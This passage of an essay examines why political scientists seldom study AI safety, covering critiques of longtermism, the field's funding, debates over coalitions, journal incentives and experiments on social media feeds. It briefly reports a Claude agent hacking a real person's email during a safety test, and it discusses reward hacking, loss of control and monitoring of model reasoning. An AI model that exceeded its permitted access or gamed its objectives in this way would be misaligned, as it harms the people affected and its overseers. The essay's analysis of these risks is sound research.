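- strong longtermism, which holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future

They found these beliefs in the most cited works on existential risk, especially Bostrom's, and very similar ones in the writing of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

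The reasoning relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp quote an example from Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist. The expected number of future people is then 10⁵². If someone lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, the expected gain is 10³² lives. (Bostrom compares the gain to a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is far too modest for these figures.)

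The benefit of a fairer election is negligible next to that number, unless the election also changes the chance of catastrophe. In this calculation, courts, rights and votes matter only as means to survival. The calculation also leaves out the question of who may take a risk on everybody's behalf. One could include legitimacy in the value of an outcome, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

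Cremer and Kemp object that this way of thinking influences governments even though few people share it, but they do not claim to have refuted it. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. They also call the field "decidedly elitist", using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as people with decision-making power whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to select.

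Cremer and Kemp make the same objection to the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what it wants, in a "Long Reflection". They reply that people must choose between values before then, because they cannot tell which dangers to remove until they know which futures are worth protecting. Ord considers AI the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next century, yet he recommends research on aligned AI. Cremer and Kemp ask why the options did not include stopping or delaying AI, or putting it under democratic control.

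In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that some people had tried to prevent publication of this criticism, largely for fear of offending funders, and that the two authors had lost friends and mentors. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied in the comments that it was not. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for similar criticism, and another commenter wrote that whoever gave the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The episode is good evidence that people feared retaliation, but not that anyone retaliated.

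Other commenters criticized the paper itself. One thought that it took on too much, often asserted claims without arguing for them, and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in democratic decisions. The last point is the best reply to Cremer and Kemp, because people who do not exist yet cannot vote, and current voters may accept risks on their behalf. Longtermists might say that they represent future people, but nobody chose them to do so, and future people cannot dismiss them if they do it badly.

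By late 2026 this cause mattered much less, because the case for working on AI risk no longer depended on the distant future. Christiano told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Anyone who accepts that can support alignment research without having a view about 10⁵⁴ future people. Some of the field's academics have also conceded part of the criticism. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), by a group that met at a workshop of Cremer's and Kemp's two institutes, acknowledged that the field was not yet pluralistic enough.

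Who decides on a pause is still an open question. If a pause depends on whether everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agrees, the staff of two companies are deciding for everybody else.

### Who enters the field and who pays

Ideas last longer when a community has its own ways of teaching them. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's practices: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and ends up building language models at a technology company without ever needing to learn about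 government.

Funding helps sustain this career path. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on "navigating transformative AI". Effective altruist donors also fund much of the training, including MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS's own figure that 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the mentors study model behaviour, most of their students probably will too.

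People from other backgrounds find it harder to enter AI safety. According to *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025), almost all entry programmes are for researchers, although there is broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 13 professionals from technology, policy, law and other fields, with an average of 15 years' experience, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Thirteen people are too few to establish much, and their difficulty may have little to do with their subject. Alex Altair, for example, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that "it's just so much easier" to take someone he already knows.

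Donors do pay attention to politics. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. If that is right, they have spent a lot to influence a democratic institution, but this spending doesn't fund research on democracy.

Some grant recipients never became deeply involved in the community. In 2022 a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried made many grants, some of which freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester. Ahmed says the professors saw the money as just another grant. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that year, but the community kept growing.

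Recruitment and funding are the best documented of the five causes. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, political science, where professors also train students to think like them. The donors also have a good defence. Federal agencies showed little interest in alignment research, and until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger. Donors who fear an AI takeover can reasonably spend their money on preventing one, much as an animal charity can prefer applicants who care about animals (a comparison from the comments on Cremer's post).

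Universities now welcome safety research, so people can enter the field without going through the forums. Funding is still concentrated, but that doesn't prevent all criticism. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has published some of the sharpest complaints about the field's insularity.

### Insiders and the fear of partisanship

For years AI safety advocates preferred to talk to executives, researchers and officials instead of the public. According to Transformer, the field grew up on the idea that a small group of very clever people, with enough money and computing power, could save the world without anyone else's help or permission. Advocates wanted to work quietly because they feared that public or political attention might set off a race towards superintelligence. The worry had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 and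 partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

Advocates also feared that AI safety would become identified with one party. A theory developed by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones helps explain why this would matter. For long periods, a few agencies, committees and interest groups handle an issue quietly and change policy in small steps. Then a crisis or a new moral framing moves the issue into open partisan conflict, and policy can change sharply in either direction. American gun control followed roughly this course after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending a right to bear arms. If AI safety followed it too, the country could lose its protections whenever the party opposed to them won.

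Research on democracy makes neutrality harder. Someone who shows that a government is weakening the courts has criticised the party in power, however good the evidence. A safety organisation that needs support from both parties might well avoid the subject. The preference for insiders is well documented, but this explanation is conjecture, since there seems to be no public record of a safety researcher dropping a project on democracy for fear of looking partisan.

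The strategy didn't even win much trust among insiders. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil".

### Richard Ngo's criticism from within

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the community brought some of this hostility on itself. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, tries to keep some research secret, and recruits students. Ngo thinks it does this more than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results, feel unusually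 responsible for the outcome, and concentrate on elites.

Outsiders cannot easily tell such behaviour from ordinary ambition, so they resist it. Ngo's examples include attacks on billionaire philanthropy, complaints about whose values AI will follow, and a movement for faster, open-source AI. He recommends more work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also wants safety advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. Above all, he wants advocates to stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that things go well, since people who believe this will try to control everyone else.

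Ngo offers no measurements, and his comparison with other advocacy groups rests on his own impressions. But if he is right, the community needs democratic theory to understand its own position as well as the effects of AI.

A later reviewer gave the piece a score of zero, arguing that Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue from becoming partisan in the United States. In the reviewer's view, Americans have sorted themselves into hostile camps, and any issue that becomes important will divide them unless there is electoral reform, such as proportional voting. This may well be true, and it weakens the hope that better manners will keep AI safety out of party conflict, but it does not answer Ngo's point about trust. The reviewer also makes this claim about electoral systems without citing any of the large political science literature on their effects.

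Ngo went further in a talk to effective altruists in Boston later in 2024. He said that AI safety had begun to affect national politics, and that people who operate on that scale can do enormous harm with good intentions. His example was environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power. He called for more sociopolitical thinking, and distinguished people who mainly fear anarchy, in which terrorists or rogue companies use AI to cause mass harm, from people who mainly fear concentrated power. The first group wants central control and the second wants decentralisation. Ngo suggested that AI governance should have checks and balances like those of a constitution, so that both groups could trust it.

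Commenters found mistakes in what the talk said about society. Ngo had blamed regulation for Europe's slower growth since 2000, when the American economy grew by about 55% and the European Union's by about 35%. One commenter pointed out that the American population had grown by about 20% and the European by 5%. Adjusting for that difference lowers American growth to about 36%, which leaves almost no gap for regulation to explain. Another commenter objected that Ngo had linked the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Silicon Valley, although the American left has campaigned for years to break up large technology companies. Ngo had also said he thought a Republican victory in that year's election would probably be better, so the talk sounded partisan to some readers even though it called for cooperation.

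A trained social scientist would probably have caught both problems before the talk. In that sense, the objections strengthen Ngo's case that the community needs better political thinking, though perhaps not his emphasis on working from first principles. This part of the gap has narrowed, since some safety researchers now study AI-assisted coups and gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people.

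### The argument over a broad coalition

Safety advocates have begun to look for public support, but they disagree about how much of their agenda to share. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer contrasts this small turnout with the public's widespread dislike of AI, and argues that people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would make natural allies.

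Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, agrees. McCoy says that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whichever groups have organised will influence the result. The industry has already organised. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours AI development, has reported raising more than $75 million. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy's allies conclude that it will reach the agenda only alongside more popular causes. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls these causes "side roads" to the destination.

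Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects the side roads to lead somewhere else. A movement that takes up everyone's complaints may drop existential risk as soon as it has to compromise, and a measure that draws a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, may do little for safety. Leicht believes that the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could squander both. Sherman's own career offers some support for this. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. (Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.)

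The danger is real. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a man who had written online about existential risk from AI. Transformer answers that decades of climate activism have not produced comparable violence against oil executives, and that political organising may give angry people something better to do. This one analogy cannot settle the question, but political scientists have studied many movements that joined broader coalitions, and could compare those that kept their original demand with those that lost it.

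The old preference for insiders has weakened. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who long treated public persuasion as a distraction, wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and Soares spoke at the March protest. But people can seek public support without taking much interest in democracy. Sherman wants an "army of surrogates" to explain the danger to their neighbours, and Leicht doubts that most people know enough to contribute usefully. Both see the public mainly as an audience. McCoy's view is closer to a political scientist's: workers, parents and voters have power of their own, and will use it for a cause only if the cause includes what they want.

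## Why political scientists seldom work on AI safety

Political scientists were slow to study AI of any kind, which partly explains why so few work on AI safety. *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (Farrell 2026) reprints a review article from the *Annual Review of Political Science* that finds the discipline has had "remarkably little to say" about AI. Henry Farrell suspects that political scientists are put off by the technical difficulty and by a public debate about whether machines will match or replace individual human minds, which seems to have little to do with parties or courts. If he is right, talk of superintelligence helped keep political scientists out of AI safety, even though it drew many other people in.

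Political science began to catch up on AI safety in 2026. But the field's standards of evidence and career rewards, along with political scientists' doubts about AI, still make the topic awkward to study.

### A demand for observed effects

Over the past two decades, political science has become much stricter about evidence for cause and effect, a change that scholars call the "credibility revolution". A convincing paper now needs a good comparison group. A study of how chatbots affect votes can have one, but a study of loss of control over AI cannot, because that has not happened in any country.

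AI safety researchers argue from what a capable system would have reason to do, how models behave in staged tests and how fast their abilities have grown. A reviewer for a political science journal may find every step plausible and still ask for data. Requiring data is a sensible way to keep speculation out of a discipline, but it favours research on harms that have already happened often enough to count and rules out any disaster that can happen only once.

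Political theorists don't need data in this sense, since they study what ought to happen. They could have taken up AI safety early, but their share of the discipline has shrunk. Normative theory fell from 17% of articles in political science journals in 2003 to 10% in 2023.

### What the leading journals reward

Those percentages come from a study of 174 journals that also tested whether the discipline rewards unusual work. The researchers collected records of 129,751 articles from 2003 to 2023 and the full text of 111,560. They ran a topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together, on the first thousand words of each text. This gave them 30 topics, including public opinion, terrorism and bureaucratic politics, and an estimate of how much of each article belonged to each topic.

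To measure an article's novelty, they took its two largest topics and counted the articles that had combined them in the previous three years. They divided this count by the number they would expect if authors combined topics by chance, and subtracted the result from 1. If chance would produce 40 articles on terrorism and public opinion, and the journals had published 10, the ratio is 0.25 and the next such article scores 0.75. An article scores 0 if its pair of topics is as common as chance predicts, and below 0 if the pair is more common than that.

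The researchers then compared articles by the same author. Novel articles were no more likely than others to appear in the 20 leading journals. Among articles in the same journal and year, one that was one standard deviation more novel got only about 1% of a standard deviation more citations. This small advantage took five to ten years to appear.

Few young political scientists can wait long for a new subject to gain acceptance. American universities awarded 989 doctorates in political science and public policy in 2024, but only 600 to 700 tenure-track jobs open each year. Those who get one usually come up for tenure after about six years. The leading journals also publish a narrower range of work than other journals. About 85% of their articles in 2023 used quantitative methods, compared with 57% across all the journals, and they gave more space to subjects such as civil war and public opinion.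 Environmental politics may be the best precedent for AI safety. Interest in it grew enormously over two decades, yet its scholars struggled to publish in the most prestigious journals.

The study supports only a modest conclusion about AI safety. It measures rare combinations of familiar topics, so an article about an AI takeover could score low on novelty if it used the vocabulary of ordinary articles about war. The data end a year after ChatGPT's release and leave out rejected manuscripts and articles that scholars did not dare to write. The researchers found a lack of reward for novelty, which is milder than a penalty. They also found that teams write more novel articles than people working alone, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to see political scientists write with AI researchers.

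### Slow publication and closed data

A political scientist who overcomes these obstacles may find that the model they studied no longer exists by the time the article appears. Farrell's review is in its journal's 2026 volume, but it describes AI investment as of early 2025 and gives GPT-4.5 as an example of a large language model. OpenAI had long since replaced that model by late 2026.

The American Political Science Association (APSA) has tried to move faster. It created a task force on AI in the autumn of 2025 (APSA 2026). In May 2026 the task force released draft chapters of its report, Persily and Tucker's *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026). The book is due in January 2027, but the editors thought the subject was changing too quickly to wait for it. Persily (2026) concedes that the pace of change nearly exceeds the capacity of "(human) academics" to analyse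 it.

Political scientists have still surveyed research on AI much sooner than they did research on social media. According to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026), Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker edited a survey of research on social media and democracy in 2020, sixteen years after Facebook began. Their drafts for a similar survey on AI came out about three and a half years after ChatGPT.

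AI may speed up the research too. In *The train has left the station*, Messing and Tucker describe using coding agents for work on statistical methods within a single month. But agents cannot make elections happen sooner, and a scholar studying whether AI has weakened a legislature has to wait for the legislature to act.

Limited access to company information is harder to fix. Farrell points out that a platform such as YouTube sorts its users into categories that can change without notice and that nobody outside the company sees directly. Companies that build language models have also become less willing to disclose what they train them on. Political scientists can question ChatGPT themselves, but they usually cannot find out who else uses it, what those people ask, or what the last update changed.

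AI safety researchers outside the companies face some of the same limits, but they can answer many of their questions from a model's outputs. A political scientist who wants to know how a chatbot affects an electorate needs data about the people who use it. Researchers have organised to demand more access, and Farrell counts the EU's Digital Services Act among the political responses to the problem.

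### Doubts that AI will transform politics

Part of the distance between the two fields comes from disagreement about how much AI will change. Farrell cites a survey in which only 6% of American firms, employing about 18% of the country's workers, reported using AI. New social technologies rarely have dramatic effects immediately, especially when organisations must change to use them. Farrell takes the possibility of large consequences seriously but expects something smaller than the Industrial Revolution, more like its aftershocks.

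Farrell also has a different idea of what AI is. The review compares large models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies. Each takes in more information than anyone could grasp, reduces it to a simplified picture, and lets people coordinate through it. Prices do this for knowledge about production, official categories for facts about society, and votes and polls for what citizens want. Language models do something similar for written culture.

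On this view it makes little sense to ask what a model wants, and Farrell says that language models only seem to have agency. The natural questions are whose knowledge the summary leaves out and who gains from controlling it. An AI safety researcher would reply that a system built on such a model can pursue a task through many steps and do harm in the process, whether or not philosophers would call it an agent. Both could be right. Farrell observes that no system of governance thinks, but bureaucracies can still drift from their founders' purposes.

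#### The risks that Jackson and Woolley would put first

A fuller case for different priorities comes from Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*. Dean Jackson runs a consultancy on democracy and technology, and Samuel Woolley is a professor of communication, so neither holds a post in political science, but they published the essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, where political scientists often write. Observers had braced for generative AI to affect the elections of 2024. With those over, Jackson and Woolley think that attention should move to three longer-term risks:

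- Efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy. A party might, for example, consult simulated voters instead of real ones.
- AI may add to the concentration of wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains.
- Economic trends in media and technology may starve sources of trustworthy information that are already weak.

They still worry about elections. Review of Democracy's *Will AI Crack the Foundations of Democracy?* (2025) mentions an article on AI's threat to elections that they published in the Guardian the same month. But people could bring about all three risks using AI systems that work as intended and stay under human control. The Journal of Democracy sums up the essay's message by calling AI's effects on democracy "a matter of choice, not fate".

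Jackson and Woolley also want policymakers to rely less on the views of people in the AI industry. Many AI safety researchers would lose some influence as a result, because they work for AI companies. The proposal is a fair response to an obvious conflict of interest, since an executive who warns that AI may soon become uncontrollable is also telling investors how powerful the product is. But this conflict would be a poor reason to dismiss safety researchers who have left the companies or never worked for them.

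Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* goes further and argues that warnings of catastrophe should not set the agenda. It argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, although developers who want to build superintelligence must eventually deal with the existential ones. The argument is strongest where attention is scarce. For example, a small regulator that spends its year on takeover scenarios may have nobody left to examine a biased welfare system. The argument is weaker for rules that address both kinds of risk, such as requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. Funders on both sides of the "missing middle" could support such rules.

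Jackson and Woolley's three risks are also predictions, so strictly requiring observed effects would count against them as well as against Christiano's. Their advantage is that they extend trends already under way, while an AI takeover depends on abilities that AI has only begun to show. The case for worrying about a takeover therefore depends largely on how capable AI systems are. Brookings judged that AI firms were "not very close" to building systems that could threaten people.

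Recent evidence weakens that judgment. In August 2026 eWeek reported that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber threats. The Claude agent that Christiano described in his Toronto lecture hacked a real person's email during a safety test. This evidence does less to weaken doubts based on slow adoption, because a government office can leave a very capable system unused for years. But a system that escaped control inside a laboratory could do harm without any office adopting it.

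The *Journal of Democracy* also published the other side of the argument. In "AI and Catastrophic Risk," Yoshua Bengio warned that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years and called for action to protect democracy and human rights as well as human existence.

### What the APSA report covers

The APSA report is the best evidence of what political scientists now consider important about AI. About 60 scholars wrote its twelve chapters, which cover topics including public opinion, the labour market and teaching.

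Flanigan, Foos and colleagues (2026) wrote the chapter on campaigns, election administration, social movements and deliberation among citizens in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*. They use a method from labour economics, dividing political work into tasks and asking which ones AI can take over, which it can help with and which it doesn't affect. In campaigns, AI produces material faster and can be more persuasive than traditional methods. Election officials have adopted little of it, and they use it only for back-office work because it produces false information. Flanigan, Foos and colleagues worry most that platforms and well-funded groups will gain control even as AI helps more people take part. They conclude that the effect on democracy depends on organisations, competition, regulation and political leadership as well as on what the technology can do.

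Many AI safety researchers start by asking what a system could do if nothing stopped it, and treat institutions as safeguards that may fail. This approach can miss the reasons why a capability goes unused. Flanigan and colleagues start with the institutions and ask what those institutions will do with the system, which can lead them to overlook a capability that no institution has dealt with before.

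*AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) is about rivalry between states, especially the United States and China. It argues that this rivalry increasingly depends on chips, data centres and institutions' ability to adopt AI. It also covers cyber operations and battlefield AI, and lists autonomous weapons among its keywords. Those weapons could raise questions about loss of control, but the abstract presents the subject as state power.

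Regulation seems to come closest to having its own chapter in *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026), which sorts governments' uses of AI into 13 categories. One of the three challenges it lists is the conflict between public service values and algorithmic optimisation, which is very close to the alignment problem. Suppose an agency tells a system to shorten waiting times, and the system does so by turning away difficult cases. An AI safety researcher would call this reward hacking. Scholars of bureaucracy would recognise it too, because human officials have long found ways to meet a target while defeating its purpose.

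The abstracts of the report's introduction and of the chapters on democracy and national security do not mention alignment, loss of control or existential risk. The chapters may well discuss these subjects, but the abstracts do not present them as central. The abstract of *AI and Political Theory* (2026), which covers justice, democracy and rights, does not mention them either. That chapter does consider whether AI systems might have rights, a question at least as speculative as loss of control. Political scientists can evidently write about a hypothetical future, and it probably helps when their discipline already has a theory for it, as it does for rights.

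The *Introduction* (2026) lists several themes that recur across the chapters: the unprecedented power of a few AI corporations, the opacity of models and the difficulty of replicating their outputs, bias, and the lack of agreed benchmarks. AI safety researchers also worry about opacity and benchmarks, for somewhat different reasons. Political scientists mainly worry that others cannot check research that depends on an opaque model, while safety researchers worry that the opacity might hide a model's deception. Both would benefit from better ways of looking inside models and from benchmarks that measure effects on institutions.

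The report's epilogue discusses the sudden arrival of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the questions they raise for political science. Tucker's experience with Messing suggests why these questions seem so pressing. Many political scientists encounter agents as research assistants that can do in an afternoon what took a graduate student a month, while AI safety researchers are asking whether anyone could stop such agents if they misbehaved.

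### Why international relations came closer

International relations is a partial exception. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, helped to found research on AI governance, the study of how institutions can steer the development of AI. The research centre he led on the subject began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked on superintelligence.

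Other political scientists came to AI through the study of war. The Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) summarises an interview with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, about dangers such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on how AI could affect the decision to go to war. Toni Erskine has posts in international relations in Canberra and at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. OpenAI has also taken up questions from political science. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues analysed deterrence and the balance of power on its behalf in *AI and International Security* (2026).

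Arms races and treaties were the first topics the two fields shared, probably because scholars of war are used to studying things that have not happened. No states have fought a full-scale nuclear war, but scholars have written a great deal about how to prevent one. They rely on formal models, war games and near misses, and AI safety researchers use much the same kinds of evidence.

The two fields also share a problem. Many safety researchers fear that developers will neglect precautions to stay ahead of their rivals. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. Suppose two states can each develop AI carefully or fast. If each prefers to go fast whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful, neither can trust the other's promises, and an agreement needs inspections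 and penalties. If each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, reassurance may be enough.

Researchers have proposed tools for both situations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published by the think tank IAPS, addresses the technical safety problem of monitoring a model's written reasoning. IAPS has also proposed regular talks between the United States and China about AI incidents, drawing on the agreement under which their militaries discuss safety at sea. Another IAPS report describes ways to check where exported AI chips end up, which is closer to inspection than talks are.

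Money and demand also helped. Defence ministries have always wanted advice on rival powers, while no ministry has a comparable need for democratic theory. Safety donors were willing to pay for some of the advice on rival powers. The *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* programme at CNAS, a Washington security think tank, describes one AI policy project that Coefficient Giving supports.

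The deepest reason may be the subject matter. Democratic theorists study disagreement over goals and over who may choose them, so they cannot assume a single actor with a settled goal. An AI researcher who models an agent with a goal can make that assumption. Someone who designs a treaty can make a similar one, treating each state as a single actor with fairly stable interests and assuming that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe.

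The two fields still engage with each other only partly. In Inkstick's *What does artificial intelligence really mean for global politics*, Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a technology with countless uses rather than a weapon. The comparison works well for armies and economies, but AI, unlike electricity, might pursue goals, and that possibility worries AI safety researchers most. Arms control may also be a poor model for AI. Inspectors can count missiles, and perhaps chips, but the APSA chapter on national security finds that AI capability is hard to measure or verify. According to the chapter, governments are therefore turning from arms-control models towards export controls, technical standards and voluntary commitments.

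Even a good treaty would depend on domestic politics. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and it would then have to survive the next change of president. The people who design treaties will therefore need help from colleagues who study legislatures and voters.

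## How feeds and chatbots affect political opinion

Political scientists know more about how social media affects voters than about how chatbots do. They have altered the feeds of thousands of people at random and then asked them about their politics. Large experiments on chatbots are newer, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped run the biggest one. So far, changes to feeds have moved opinions less than many critics expected, but a single conversation with a chatbot can shift them quite a lot, at least when researchers pay people to have it.

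### How a feed chooses posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees. Most platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as views, clicks and watch time, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

1. It collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and often some from accounts the user doesn't.
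2. For each post, it estimates from past behaviour how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, after a few adjustments such as spacing out posts from the same account.
5. It records what the user does next, which improves later predictions.

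Suppose a company ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A calm post about a tax bill has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. An insulting post about the same bill has a 4% chance of each, so it scores 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44. The insulting post ranks higher, although fewer people like it and some of the comments will be complaints. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting hostility. AI safety researchers would recognise it as a kind of reward hacking.

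Such a feed could change beliefs by showing some claims more often than others, and could make people more hostile by showing them the worst of the other side. Political scientists call dislike of the opposing party and its supporters affective polarisation. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, describe a loop that many scholars suspect, in which users engage with posts that match their politics, the system shows them more of the same, and they become more polarised. Researchers can easily observe the first two steps but need an experiment to establish the third.

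Platforms can also affect whether people vote. During the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers tested messages encouraging people to vote in a randomised experiment on 61 million Facebook users. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, which follows up that work, the messages brought roughly 60,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, or about one extra vote for every 180 users. The experiment didn't test a ranking system, but it shows that effects too small to notice in any one person can add up to many votes.

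### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Meta let outside academics work with its researchers to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election. In one experiment, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some consenting users for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less incivility. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

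Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of echo chambers in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they moved down posts in users' feeds from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Even with 23,377 participants, they detected no change in any of eight measures of political attitudes.

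The echo chambers were also milder than often assumed. The median American user got about half of all content from like-minded sources, and only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from them. Politics made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and a little over half of that came from like-minded sources. So the treatment probably removed explicitly political posts amounting to little more than 1% of a typical feed, along with many nonpolitical posts. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, so people saw only slightly more from the other side. This was unlikely to change many minds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

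Two other experiments made more drastic changes. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises one that removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. The share of news from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, but polarisation stayed the same, and users may have known less about the news as a result. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in which some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Political participation fell, mainly online, but the effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. Deactivating Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, but that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

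Nearly all of this evidence is American. An exception is *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a deactivation experiment during France's 2022 presidential election. As in earlier studies, people who deactivated Facebook felt slightly better and knew less about the news.

During Guess and colleagues' study of chronological feeds, Meta temporarily changed its ordinary feed to limit false claims about voter fraud after the 2020 election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* later showed that these measures reduced misinformation in the control group, so the study compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the change, according to Courthouse News. This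 flaw undermines any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, since the people who saw more untrustworthy content still didn't measurably change their views.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Twitter, now called X, ran a similar experiment for years, keeping a control group on the chronological feed after it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group of nearly two million active accounts to measure how much the algorithm increased the reach of politicians' tweets. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left. The study measured what people saw but had no data on what they came to think of it.

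Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also measured opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Without the company's help, they paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, with a main sample of 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, people who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party loyalty and hostility did not change.

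Among people who already used the ranked feed, switching it off had no effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed conservative posts about 20% more often, liberal posts about 3% more often and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People new to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, whose posts would then reach them even in chronological order.

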